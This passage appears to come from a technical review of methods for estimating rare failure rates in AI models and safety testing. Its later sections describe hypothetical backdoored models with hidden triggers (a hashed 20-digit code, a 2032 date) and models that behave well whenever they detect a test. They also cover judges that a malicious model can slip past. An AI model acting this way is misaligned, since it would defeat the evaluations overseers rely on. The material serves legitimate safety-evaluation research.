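A weak judge is more useful for choosing which answers people should label than as a control variate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a risk score this way, to select content for labelling but never as a label. With the judge from the table and a failure rate of 0.001%, the best split sends about 23% of the labelling effort to flagged answers, which make up 1% of the total. After the results are weighted to correct for this oversampling, the split reduces the number of labels needed from 10 million to about 1.7 million. Using the same judge as a control variate would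 save less than 0.1%. The bound that Dorner and colleagues prove doesn't apply here because people no longer label a random subset.

### Potentials on prefixes

A language model provides another source of control variates, because it computes the probability of every possible next token as it writes. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh, Vieira and Cotterell) uses these probabilities. It starts with a potential φ, which assigns a number to every prefix, such as a rough estimate of the chance that the text will end in failure. For a finished text, φ equals F.

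Each new token changes φ. The tester can calculate the average change exactly by weighting the value of φ after each possible token by that token's probability. The actual change minus the average change has a mean of zero, so the sum of these differences over the whole text is a control with an exactly known mean. Subtracting it from F with k = 1 leaves

φ(empty text) + Σ [average φ after the next token − φ(prefix)]

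where the sum runs over all the prefixes of the sampled text.

If φ is the true probability that a prefix leads to failure, the average change is always zero and every text gives exactly p. In practice, φ can only approximate this probability.

Consider again the three-token text that fails only if it is AAA, where each token is A with probability 0.1:

| Potential for unfinished texts | Relative variance per text |
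|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | 999 |
| Always zero | 99 |
| Half the ideal score | 25 |
| The ideal score | 0 |
| Ten times the ideal score | 8,019 |

With a potential of zero, the tester records 0.1 whenever the text begins with AA, without waiting to see the last token, much as Kahn and Mann calculated the second die instead of throwing it. The last row has a higher variance than plain sampling. Unlike in splitting, the size of the numbers matters here. Using the best k, about 0.17 instead of 1, lowers that variance to 668.

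Re and colleagues also show that this kind of averaging can increase the variance. In their counterexample, two possible texts have the same total, so plain sampling has no variance, but averaging each token's contribution separately introduces some. This corrects a 2025 paper on estimating the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which replaced each token's contribution with its average and stated that this could never increase the variance.

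When no formula for the potential φ is available, the tester can train a model to predict failure from prefixes. Training and evaluating the model on the same texts would bias the estimate, because the model could partly memorise which texts failed. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the texts into, say, five groups and evaluating each group with a model trained on the other four. To choose among several potentials, the tester repeats the procedure within each set of four groups.

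The gains depended heavily on how well the potential predicted the outcome:

| Quantity estimated | Potential | Median reduction in variance | Equivalent increase in plain samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a word sequence, GPT-2 | Calculated from the model's own probabilities | 99%, at equal compute | 81-fold |
| Probability of detecting a watermark, OPT-1.3B | Simple formula | 36% | 1.6-fold |
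| Probability of a given readability range, TinyStories-8M | Learned from samples | 12% | 1.1-fold |

(The last row compares with importance sampling instead of plain sampling.)

For word sequences, the model calculates, at every position in every text, the chance that the full sequence comes next. A text therefore contributes to the estimate even if the sequence never appears in it. None of the sequences of seven or more tokens appeared in 4 million plain samples, but 4,000 samples with the potential gave an estimate for each of them. The 99% figure covers the 3,700 of 7,647 sequences for which Re and colleagues could measure the gain well enough. The same calculation would work for forbidden keywords or unsafe commands, but not for harmful answers that can take countless forms.

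The watermark experiment used a scheme that makes a pseudorandom half of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens, more likely at each step. A detector counts the green tokens and reports a watermark if there are enough. The potential treats every remaining token as green with the same fixed probability, even though some passages leave the model much less choice than others. The variance fell by a median of 44% when the probability of detection was between 0.1% and 50%, but by only 3% when it was 99% or more. In the latter case the rare event is a missed detection, which is a failure a safety tester might want to measure.

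For the readability experiment, Re and colleagues repeated Dorman and colleagues' tilted sampling of children's stories and kept the next-token probabilities. Readability is harder to predict from a prefix than the appearance of a word sequence, because it depends on word and sentence lengths throughout the text rather than on a few particular tokens in a row. Even so, the 12% reduction had the same effect as generating about 900,000 more stories. It is a median over 64 ranges of readability, both common and rare, so we can't tell from it how much the method helps in the extreme tails.

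Importance sampling also limits what a potential can do, because the potential removes variation in the outcome but not in the weights. In the normal example with a proposal centred at 4, ordinary importance sampling has a relative variance of 4.5. The ideal potential would replace every outcome, including the harmless ones, with p, which is then multiplied by the weight. The weights of harmless draws can be huge, so the relative variance would rise to about 8.9 million. A well-chosen k prevents this by keeping the correction close to zero.

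Re and colleagues' method needs the model's next-token probabilities, so it doesn't work with an API that returns only text.

### Controls after importance sampling

Control variates can be much more effective when importance sampling has already made failures common. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) combined the two methods in simulated overtaking in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*. The tested vehicle approaches two slower cars in the next lane, and the rear one may cut in front of it. A run counts as a failure if the tested vehicle then hits that car.

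The search for dangerous manoeuvres used three surrogates, which are simple formulas for how a driver follows the car ahead: the intelligent driver model and two versions of the full velocity difference model, one with weak braking and one with strong braking. Each surrogate predicts which manoeuvres would cause a crash, and these predictions define its proposal Qⱼ. The runs were sampled from a mixture Q of the three proposals.

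A mixture protects against relying on one bad surrogate, but it wastes runs on the proposals that fit poorly. The controls recover much of this loss. For each run x, the control for surrogate j is the ratio

Qⱼ(x)/Q(x)

The control Qⱼ/Q has a mean of exactly 1 under the mixture Q, because Q cancels and the probabilities under Qⱼ add up to 1. Suppose half the runs come from the ideal proposal and half from one that produces only harmless runs. For a failure, the weighted result is 2p and the control for the ideal proposal is 2. For a harmless run, both are 0. The two are perfectly correlated, so subtracting p × (control − 1) from the weighted result gives p on every run. The tester doesn't need to know p in advance, because a linear regression of the results on the controls finds the coefficient.

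A run of up to 20 seconds has more than 1,400 dimensions, which creates too many possible controls. A ten-second run with ten proposals and ten steps per second would need 10¹⁰² controls, one for each combination of proposals over time. Sparse control variates use only the critical moments, when the importance sampler changes another car's behaviour. Yang, Sun and colleagues grouped the runs by their number of critical moments and fitted a separate regression in each group.

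They counted the runs needed for a 90% confidence interval with a half-width of 30% of the estimate, averaged over 200 reshufflings of the results:

| Method | Runs | Further saving |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 120 million | – |
| Importance sampling | 8.7 million | 13.8-fold |
| Importance sampling with sparse controls | 1.3 million | 6.8-fold |

These figures correspond to a crash probability of about one in four million, by the formula for plain sampling. In the original order of the runs, the control variates gave a further 11.4-fold saving, so a single ordering can be misleading. An earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), reported a further saving of about 30-fold.

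Across twelve settings of the tested vehicle's driving model, the additional saving ranged from 6.8-fold to 13.4-fold, with a mean of about 10. It was smallest when the tested vehicle was identical to one of the surrogates. Yang, Sun and colleagues explain that a mismatch between the tested vehicle and the surrogates slows importance sampling more than it weakens the control variates, so the control variates can save more.

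All of the tested vehicles used versions of the intelligent driver model, which was also one of the surrogates. A vehicle driven by a neural network may crash in situations that none of the three surrogates predicts. The proposals would then seldom produce those crashes, and the controls would be only weakly correlated with them.

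## Why weights break down in many dimensions

An importance weight is a product with one factor for each random choice that the proposal samples differently from the target distribution. Each overtaking run contained more than 1,400 random numbers, and a chatbot's answer may contain hundreds of tokens. Even if every factor is close to 1, the variance of the product can grow exponentially with the number of factors.

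### A thousand irrelevant variables

Suppose failure still means Z above 4, but each case also includes 1,000 other standard normal variables that don't affect the outcome. The tester fits the proposal's centre with the cross-entropy method, using 100 failing samples of equal weight. The best centre for each irrelevant variable is 0, but an average of 100 standard normal draws has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the fitted centres will typically be off by about that much.

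To keep the arithmetic simple, centre the proposal at 4 for Z, as before, and at 0.1 for each of the other variables. Shifting an irrelevant normal variable by s multiplies the mean square of the recorded values by exp(s²). A thousand shifts of 0.1 multiply it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000:

| Irrelevant variables shifted by 0.1 | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 450 |
| 100 | 1,400 |
| 500 | 82,000 |
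| 1,000 | 12 million |
| 2,000 | 270 billion |

Plain sampling needs 3.2 million samples however many variables there are, so this proposal stops being useful at about 870 irrelevant variables.

The estimate is still unbiased, but with 1,000 irrelevant variables, about one draw in 1,300 contributes half of its expected value. About 70% of runs of 450 draws contain none of these draws, and their estimates average half the true probability.

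More failing samples would help, because the sum of the squared shifts is roughly the number of variables divided by the number of failing samples. With 1,000 failing samples, the mean square would rise only by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The tester therefore needs about as many failing samples as there are variables, and that many are hard to collect when failures are rare.

A tester who knew that the 1,000 variables were irrelevant could leave their factors out of the weight. The estimate would still be unbiased, and 450 samples would be enough again. But testers of neural networks seldom know which variables they can ignore.

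### The exponential of the divergence

As a general rule, importance sampling needs roughly exp(D) samples (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015, *The sample size required in importance sampling*). Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal Q\* to the actual one, computed with natural logarithms. The cross-entropy method minimizes this same divergence.

The rough figure of exp(D) samples omits an important factor. For a failure x, let R again be the ratio Q\*(x)/Q(x), which is how many times more likely x is under Q\* than under the proposal Q. D is the average of ln R over true failures, but ln R varies between failures. The tester therefore needs exp(D) samples times a factor large enough to cover this variation. With far fewer than exp(D) samples, the estimate will probably be much too low.

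Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) replace the two bounds with an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. Over a series of increasingly hard problems, the estimate converges on the true probability if and only if R/n shrinks towards zero for a typical true failure. This makes sense because a failure that the proposal produces R times too rarely will usually be missing from a run with far fewer than R draws.

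In the example, Z contributes 1.5 nats to D and each irrelevant variable contributes 0.005. The total is 6.5 nats, which corresponds to about 640 samples. The spread of ln R is about 3.3 nats, and adding twice that to D raises the number of samples to about 450,000, still far below the 12 million calculated from the variance.

The two figures differ because draws too rare to appear in most runs can dominate the variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that sample sizes based on the variance are often much larger than good performance requires. In one of their examples, the tester tosses 100 fair coins to learn about coins that land heads 70% of the time. The estimated sample size is about 3,700 using the divergence, before any allowance for spread, and 2.8 million using the variance.

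Beh and colleagues show that a proposal can have low divergence and still give an estimate with infinite variance. They let the cross-entropy method choose the spread of a normal proposal as well as its centre. For Z above 4, the best fit is centred at 4.23 with a standard deviation of only 0.22. Its divergence is about 0.4 nats, and it stays near that value however high the threshold and however many variables there are. The variance is infinite because the narrow proposal produces values far above 4 much too rarely. Such a proposal gives a rough answer quickly but may be slow to give a precise one. They conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster once there are enough samples for it to work.

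For plain sampling, R is 1/p for every failure, so D is −ln p. D is therefore 10.4 nats for Z above 4 and 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million failure. A proposal with D above −ln p is further from the ideal than the target distribution is.

### Why length matters for text

The divergence between two distributions over texts is the sum of the average divergences at each token. Suppose that, at every token, the ideal proposal would choose evenly between two options and the actual proposal chooses one of them 65% of the time. That is a divergence of about 0.05 nats per token. Over 200 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, and the rule gives about 22,000 samples. These are the figures for other lengths and divergences, before any allowance for spread:

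| Divergence per token | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ |
| 0.005 nats | 3 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.0005 nats | 1 | 3 | 22,000 |

Importance sampling beats plain sampling on a one-in-a-million failure only if the total stays below about 13.8 nats. That allows an average of 0.07 nats per token for a 200-token text, but only 0.0007 for a 20,000-token text.

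The ideal proposal differs from the original model by exactly −ln p nats in total, no matter how long the text is. In a long text, the average difference per token between failing and ordinary answers is therefore very small, and most of the total probably lies in a few decisive tokens. A steered or retrained copy usually changes much more than that. It may write shorter sentences or use different greetings, and every token these changes affect alters the weight in the same way as the 1,000 irrelevant variables.

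Several of the earlier experiments used texts too short to test this. Yang, Mittal and colleagues, who trained a copy of the model to fail more often, used texts of 10 and 50 tokens. Their savings of several thousandfold would carry over to answers forty times as long only if the proposal were far closer to the ideal at each token.

### What structural engineers learned

Structural engineers had the same problem when they began to model earthquakes and buildings with many uncertain parameters. In *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, Au and Beck (2002) examined the common case in which all the parameters are standard normal. They found that a proposal centred on the most likely failure works in high dimensions only if its covariance matrix stays close to the identity matrix, so the tester may move the proposal but should hardly change its spread.

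If the proposal keeps all 1,000 irrelevant variables centred at 0 but is 10% wider than the target distribution in each of them, the mean square rises by a factor of about 4 million. If it is 10% narrower, the factor is about 2 trillion.

The proposal that Bai and colleagues used for piecewise linear networks meets this condition because it keeps the original spread. With a single centre *a*, the weight depends only on how far a sample lies in the direction of *a*. Extra dimensions therefore don't degrade the weight, but they do make *a* harder to find.

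Au and Beck also concluded that proposals built from a preliminary set of random samples generally don't work in high dimensions. The reason is partly geometric. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, examine where samples from a high-dimensional normal distribution lie. With 1,000 standard normal variables, nearly every sample is between 30 and 33 from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. Two independent samples are typically about 45 apart.

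The same is true of samples that fail. The failing point nearest the centre is only 4 away, but a random failing sample is about 32 away, and nearly all of that distance is in irrelevant directions. If the tester centres a normal proposal on one such sample, the proposal's draws will lie about 45 from the centre, where the target distribution almost never produces anything, and the weights become useless. Averaging 100 failing samples reduces the irrelevant part of the shift from about 32 to about 3.2, which is much better but still too much, as the first table shows.

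### The number of directions that matter

But 1,000 dimensions are harmless if the proposal changes only one of them. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) make this point in *Importance Sampling*, where they call the usual statement that importance sampling suffers from high dimension vacuous until someone defines "dimension".

Importance sampling can use measurements to update an estimate of something unknown, such as the temperature of the atmosphere at every point of a grid. The proposal is the distribution before the measurements, and the weights turn it into the distribution after them. A weather model may have a billion unknowns, but the measurements may provide information about only a few combinations of them. The two distributions agree in the other directions, which therefore add nothing to the variance of the weights.

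Agapiou and colleagues show that the number of samples needed depends on an intrinsic dimension, which measures how informative the data are compared with prior knowledge, not simply the number of directions. One extremely precise measurement can make importance sampling hard even with a single unknown, just as a failure can be rare even when it depends on a single variable.

The same reasoning applies to the normal example, where the variance of the weights depends only on the sum of the squared shifts. Shifting a thousand variables by 0.1 each increases that variance as much as shifting one irrelevant variable by 3.16. High dimension matters because it gives the tester many variables in which to make small errors.

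This is correct, but it helps only a tester who can find the right directions. Beh and colleagues calculate the effect of an error in direction when a single direction matters. If the proposal keeps its original spread and points 30 degrees off the right direction, the divergence rises by at least 2.2 nats for Z above 4, which means about nine times as many samples. For Z above 10, it rises by at least 12.7 nats, which means about 340,000 times as many. Rarer failures therefore require a more accurate direction, and the tester has fewer examples from which to estimate it.

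It is also unclear how much of the theory of intrinsic dimension applies to neural networks. Agapiou and colleagues prove their results for linear problems with normally distributed noise, and cite only empirical evidence that similar ideas hold elsewhere. A language model can begin a harmful answer in many ways, and the relevant directions may depend on the words it has already written.

### Changing fewer choices

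If most choices don't matter, the proposal should leave them alone. Angell and colleagues do this when they let the steered model write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. The divergence then has two parts:

D = divergence over the opening + average of −ln ψ(opening)

As before, ψ is the chance that the original model produces a failure when it continues from a given prefix, and the average is over true failures. Suppose the steered model writes only the first 20 tokens, with a divergence of 0.05 nats per token, and the original model then has an even chance of failing. The steered tokens contribute 20 × 0.05 = 1 nat and the even chance contributes ln 2 ≈ 0.7 nats, for a total of 1.7 nats. If the steered model wrote all 200 tokens, the total would be 10 nats.

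The second part becomes large if the failure depends on a later decision. If an opening leads to failure in only one of 1,000 continuations, the second part is at least 6.9 nats, and the tester has to wait for the original model to fail by itself. This might well happen with a model that agrees to help, works normally for several pages and then makes a dangerous mistake.

In driving, a tester can limit interventions to the critical moments, as Yang, Sun and colleagues did in the overtaking study. At all other moments the weight's factor was exactly 1, so most of the 1,400 dimensions had no effect on the weight. But a crash that develops from moments the surrogates rate as safe is no more common in the altered traffic than in ordinary traffic. If one occurs, its weight is near 1 while the expected crashes have tiny weights, so it can dominate the estimate.

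Another option is to change every choice only slightly, as O'Kelly and colleagues did with their simulated drivers. This keeps the weights stable but limits how common the proposal can make failures.

The tester can also draw some complete cases from the target distribution and compute the weights under the mixture. If half the draws come from the target, no weight exceeds 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of plain sampling. In the example with 1,000 irrelevant variables, this reduces the samples needed from 12 million to roughly a million, a third of what plain sampling needs. With many more variables, the advantage disappears and half the draws are wasted.

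### Why random walks slow down

Splitting over inputs doesn't use importance weights, and in the ideal case its error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Having many dimensions instead makes it harder for the Markov chains to separate the copies.

Suppose a random walk through 1,000 standard normal variables proposes changing all of them at once, by random amounts with standard deviation s. The new point is usually further from the centre than the old one, and the logarithm of its density is lower by 1,000 × s²/2 on average. If s is 1, the average drop is 500, and the walk practically never accepts the step. For it to accept about a quarter of its steps, s has to be about 0.075.

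Steps this small make slow progress because they go back and forth. Moving one variable by one standard deviation takes about 180 accepted steps, or roughly 750 attempts, and both numbers grow in proportion to the number of variables. Webb and colleagues saw the effect of dimension when they tested image classifiers and needed longer chains for colour photographs than for handwritten digits.

A componentwise chain avoids much of this. It proposes a change to each variable, accepts or rejects the changes one at a time, and then checks the score of the complete new case. Rejecting one variable's change doesn't affect the others, so the steps can stay large however many variables there are. This requires the variables to be independent under the target distribution, and the tokens of ordinary text are not. The score check also accepts or rejects all the remaining changes together. This causes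 few problems if failure depends on one direction, but if a failure needs hundreds of pixels to have particular values, changing them all at once will usually destroy it.

A chain can also follow the gradient of the density, as Parulekar and Liu's method does on 512 activation components. For smooth distributions, the number of steps then typically grows with the cube root of the number of dimensions, so a thousand times as many dimensions require about ten times as many steps instead of a thousand times as many. But the chain still stalls if most steps would take it below the current level.

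Chains over text have neither smooth densities nor independent parts. A chain that edits one randomly chosen token at a time needs about 16,000 steps to try every position in a 2,000-token prompt. Dorman and colleagues' chain rewrites everything after a random cut. The cut falls within the first ten tokens 10% of the time for a text of 100 tokens, but only 0.05% of the time for one of 20,000. Each step on the longer text writes about 10,000 new tokens, so the chain generates around 20 million tokens for each attempt to change the opening.

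### Long reasoning and agent runs

Models that reason before answering can use tens of thousands of tokens. Eshra and colleagues found that some of GPT-5.4's answers reached the limit of 20,000 tokens. An AI agent may write even more. If it calls a model 100 times and each call produces 2,000 tokens, the run contains 200,000 tokens. For a run of that length, importance sampling can beat plain sampling on a one-in-a-million failure only if the proposal's average divergence from the ideal is below 0.00007 nats per token.

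Only the tokens the model writes count towards this total. The agent's tools and the websites it visits respond by the same rules under both distributions, so their probabilities cancel out of the weight and the tester doesn't need to know them.

If the failure is a particular action, such as deleting a database, the tester could alter the model only where it chooses an action, not where it reasons. That reduces the number of factors in the weight from 200,000 to perhaps a few hundred. However, the reasoning often settles the choice before the model writes the command. If the model has just reasoned that it should keep the database, a proposal that makes it write the delete command anyway produces a text that the original model would almost never write. That text has a weight close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the estimate. The tester would have to alter the reasoning as well, and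 finding the few sentences that matter is much harder than finding the command.

Weighted ensemble sampling avoids the problem because the original model writes every token, so no factors accumulate. Testers need a score for identifying dangerous runs long before the failure. They also have to copy runs partway through, which for an agent means copying its files, open programs and accounts along with its text. They can do this with a virtual machine, but not with an outside website that the agent has already changed.

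## Errors that the reported uncertainty does not show

A tester calculates an error bar from the spread of the samples, so it does not account for kinds of failure that no sample reached or for wrong verdicts from the judge. A run often shows some sign that the weights vary too much, but usually no sign that the samples missed part of the failure region.

### Half the probability with a small error bar

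In the two-sided example, where failure means Z above 4 or below −4, a proposal centred at 4 captures only half of the true failure probability of 6.33 in 100,000. With 450 draws, the 95% confidence interval typically runs from 2.5 to 3.8 in 100,000. This interval is narrow but excludes the true value.

The estimator is still unbiased, because rare runs that contain a draw below −4 supply the half of the average that other runs miss. About one run in 3.6 trillion contains such a draw, and the draw's enormous weight makes that run return an estimated probability of 59 million or more. The true relative variance per sample is about 10¹⁵, some 70 billion times that of plain sampling, but the value estimated from the draws in an ordinary run is 4.5.

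The error can be much larger than a factor of two. If the second part of the failure region begins at −3, it contains 98% of the failures, but the same proposal still misses it in almost every run, so the estimate is 44 times too low. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this. In its setting, the system fails above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred at γ. As γ grows, the estimate approaches the probability of the upper part alone unless the number of draws grows exponentially, and the error calculated from the samples stays deceptively moderate.

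They also show that standard methods can underestimate the failure probability. In a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, but its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method was accurate with a mixture of two normals, but choosing two requires knowing, or guessing, that the failure region has two important parts.

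### A score that leads the wrong way

A badly chosen score can cause errors in splitting, much as a misplaced proposal can in importance sampling. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017 preprint, published 2019), Breitung argues that the method relies on hidden assumptions about the shape of the score, and constructs examples that violate them.

One of these has two standard normal inputs, X and Y. The system fails when X exceeds 4 or Y exceeds 5, so more than 99% of failures come from X. The score is the negative of a gap, which reaches zero at failure. The gap is the smaller of these two numbers:

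- for X, 0.85 − 0.1X up to X = 3.5, and 4 − X beyond it
- for Y, 2.3 − Y up to Y = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1Y beyond it

Raising Y closes the gap quickly at first and then very slowly. Raising X does the opposite. From the normal distribution we can work out which samples qualify as the level rises:

| Largest gap allowed | Condition on X | Condition on Y | Share of qualifying samples that meet the condition on X |
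|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | above 3.7 | above 2 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | above 3.8 | above 3 | 5% |
| 0.1 | above 3.9 | above 4 | 60% |
| 0 (failure) | above 4 | above 5 | 99% |

When the gap is 0.3, only two or three of the 500 samples per level would have a large X. If the run loses them, the random walk rarely produces a large X again, because X would have to drift above 3.7 by chance. The run then measures only the failures from Y and estimates a failure probability of about 3 in 10 million, roughly 110 times too low.

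Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, ran splitting 10,000 times on this problem, keeping the top fifth of the samples at each level. They also tested a repair that divides the space into cones spreading out from the centre and sets a separate level in each. The typical errors below are root-mean-square errors on a logarithmic scale, converted into factors:

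| Samples per level | Mean of ordinary splitting (true value 3.19 × 10⁻⁵) | Typical error, ordinary splitting | Typical error, cones that separate the two parts | Typical error, badly placed cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 138-fold | 6-fold | 135-fold |
| 500 | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 78-fold | 3-fold | 76-fold |
| 1,000 | 3.21 × 10⁻⁵ | 36-fold | 2-fold | 38-fold |
| 4,000 | 3.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 5-fold | 1.5-fold | 6-fold |

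With 500 samples per level, the mean over all runs is within about 1% of the true probability, but most single runs are far too low. The typical error implies that roughly four runs in five lost the side with large X. The remaining runs must then average about five times the true probability to offset the low ones.

The repair works only if the two parts of the failure region are in different cones. In the last column, Kanjilal and Bect divided the plane into positive and negative X, which put the main part in the same cone as half of the smaller one, and the advantage disappeared. They suggest that engineers often know roughly where a system fails and can place the cones accordingly. Without that knowledge, the obvious choice is one cone for every combination of input signs, which requires 1,024 cones for ten inputs and far too many to be practical for a thousand.

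Losing part of the failure region doesn't always make the estimate less accurate. In a second example, Kanjilal and Bect used a region with four equally likely parts. Splitting often lost some of them, but its estimates were slightly more accurate than those of the repaired method. This was because the early levels had counted samples moving toward all four parts, and the later levels were equally hard to pass in each. The lost parts could still have misled a tester about how the system fails.

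Breitung also objects to the usual error bars for splitting. In 500 runs on a simpler problem, the estimates were so skewed that an interval built from their mean and standard deviation had little meaning. Their logarithms were close to normal, so an interval calculated from them was reasonable. Using logarithms accounts for the skew, but not for failures that the runs missed.

### A score that stays flat

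In Breitung's example a larger sample eventually helps, but it may not help against a hidden trigger, a specific input that makes a network respond completely differently. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a certain 20-digit code, and the target distribution makes every code equally likely, so the failure probability is 10⁻²⁰. If the score counted the correct leading digits, each level would have a probability of one in ten, and ideal splitting would need about 360,000 samples for a relative error of 10%. If the score doesn't change until all 20 digits are right, splitting has no intermediate levels, and the tester would have to try about 10²⁰ codes to see one failure.

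A model with a flat score is easy to build. The model could apply a cryptographic hash function to its input and compare the result with a stored value. Such a function turns any input into a scrambled number and is practically impossible to run backwards. A code with 19 correct digits then scores no better than a random one, and gradients give no sign that it is closer.

Triggers can also be ordinary facts about the world. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's work, Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could put newspaper articles with altered dates in the prompt, but a capable model might notice that other details didn't fit. It would then behave well in every test, and neither its answers nor a score based on them would show how close any prompt had come to convincing it.

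### Aiming for an upper bound

If an estimate may miss failures, a tester might prefer one that errs on the high side. Arief and colleagues construct such an estimate under a condition they call orthogonal monotonicity. It requires that all the relevant inputs are positive and that if an input fails, so does any input at least as large in every coordinate. For instance, if a certain pattern of braking by the car in front causes a crash, braking at least as hard at every moment must also cause one.

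A harmless run is then informative about many other inputs, because everything in the box between that input and zero must be harmless too. The method uses this as follows:

1. Collect samples near the failure region with any existing method, such as cross-entropy, and run the system on them.
2. Draw the box for every harmless sample. The true failure region lies entirely outside the boxes.
3. Train a small ReLU network to separate failures from harmless samples, then lower its threshold for calling an input a failure until everything it calls harmless lies inside the boxes.
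4. Find all the dominating points of the region that the network calls a failure, by the same kind of exact search that Bai and colleagues used.
5. Estimate the probability of that larger region by importance sampling, with one normal distribution centred on each point.

A poor network makes the bound loose but not wrong, apart from ordinary sampling error. Reversing the construction gives a lower bound, since everything beyond a known failure must also fail. Step 3 uses a network because the boxes have a jagged outline. In the two-dimensional problem, the boxes alone produced 64 dominating points, while the network produced two, the correct number.

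With 30,000 samples, the bounds contained the true value at every setting, even when that value was as small as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The upper bound from the network was up to a hundred times tighter than the one from the boxes alone. Arief and colleagues then simulated a car following a human driver whose behaviour depended on 15 normal variables. They calculate that they could check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸ with 1,000 runs, which take about 400 seconds, while plain sampling would take 3.7 months.

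The driving result is weaker evidence, because plain sampling never produced a crash and there was no true value to compare with. Arief and colleagues also describe the driving problem only as close to monotone, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews methods of this kind and finds that the strongest bounds all depend on geometric conditions that are hard to check.

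The condition is probably false for most neural networks. A slightly altered picture can fool a classifier that labels a more heavily altered one correctly, and tokens have no natural order of severity. The method also needs samples close to the failure region, because boxes from randomly drawn inputs cover little of the probability in high dimensions. In 15 dimensions, the box of a randomly drawn positive input contains on average one in 32,768 of the other positive inputs, so 10,000 such boxes could rule out at most about 31% of the probability.

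### When the judge is wrong

So far we have assumed that the failure test is correct. Suppose that a model fails once in a million answers, and that the judge catches every failure but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Among 100 million answers, the judge flags about 10,100, of which 100 are real failures. Plain sampling then gives a failure rate of 1.01 in 10,000 with a reported relative error of 1%, although this overstates the true rate about a hundredfold.

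Importance sampling would converge to the same wrong estimate faster. The ideal proposal for estimating how often the judge flags answers draws only flagged answers, in their natural proportions, so 99% of its samples are false alarms. A proposal fitted to these samples tends to produce answers that the judge wrongly flags. Real failures may then make up even less than 1% of its samples, particularly if a few simple phrases are enough to trigger a flag.

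People can correct for false alarms by checking a random sample of the flagged answers, drawn in proportion to their weights. If 1% are real failures, checking about 9,900 answers estimates that share with a relative error of 10%. Multiplying that share by the judge's alarm rate estimates the true failure rate, with far less work than reading 100 million answers.

Missed failures are harder to correct for because they are among the unflagged answers, which nobody has a reason to check. If people read 10,000 unflagged answers and find nothing wrong, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of missed failures, which is 300 times the true failure rate in this example.

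When a model is more capable than its judge, the Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker but trusted model as the judge and giving it advantages such as more time, permission to question the stronger model, and the ability to run experiments. A judge that catches dangerous actions only occasionally could still distinguish a model that sometimes takes them from one that never does. But if the judge always misses some dangerous actions and the model can identify them, a malicious model can look harmless.

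False alarms can hide the same difference. With the judge above, a harmless model has an alarm rate of 1.00 in 10,000 and a dangerous one has a rate of 1.01 in 10,000. Telling them apart by plain sampling would take about 800 million answers from each, and the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be exactly the same for both. Wu and Hilton therefore want a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could meet it by accident.

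### Estimating without finding a failure

Every method that has to observe a failure is limited by how well it can find one. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a failing input. But a failure probability can be easy to estimate even when failing inputs are impossible to find. For example, if a model outputs the 256-bit hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives that output a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷.

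ARC concludes that testers need methods that analyse the network itself. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all unusually large, and each is that large in one case in 100. If the quantities are independent, the probability of a catastrophic action is 10⁻⁴⁰, which the tester can calculate without ever observing one. Hilton applies the idea to the 2032 example, in which the tester writes articles with randomly chosen presidents and other details, without knowing which combination would convince the model. Analysing the network could reveal that passing several internal checks together triggers the bad behaviour, and the tester could then estimate how often all of them would pass.

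The main weakness is the assumption of independence. ARC gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input in one layer, computes it again in the next, and checks whether the results match, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time and can't follow the function would treat the results as two independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match. ARC also accepts that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general. It hopes for a weaker kind of estimate, one that uses all the information that went into training the model and so would show if the model has learned to misbehave deliberately.

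In the essay *Low Probability Estimation*, a former ARC researcher doubts that even this is possible, partly because some of the necessary information isn't in the network. For example, a model might fail on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once, and each property might appear twice in a sample of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of failure is 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on what people write, and the network may contain no information about that.

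ARC replies that testers need to know only as much as the model does. The critic spent a year at ARC and still can't explain what that standard means. The critic also gives the example of estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". Many unlikely stories could lead to that ending, and the critic sees no way to add up their probabilities.

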